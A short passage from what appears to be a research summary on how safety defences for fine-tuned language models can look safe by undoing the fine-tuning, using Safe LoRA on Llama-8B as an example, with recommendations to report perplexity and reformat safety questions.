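A defence can also look safe because it has undone the fine-tuning. When the team chose the *Safe LoRA* version of Llama-8B with the lowest harmfulness on the mathematics task, only 2.5 per cent of its answers were harmful. But its accuracy was 49.7 per cent, compared with 45.9 per cent before fine-tuning and 68.5 per cent with ordinary LoRA, so it kept only about a sixth of the accuracy gain from ordinary LoRA.

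Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model, alongside every safety score, since high perplexity can reveal incoherent answers. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the fine-tuning task. For example, a model that answers only with letters can't write dangerous instructions, but it may still pick the correct ones from a list.
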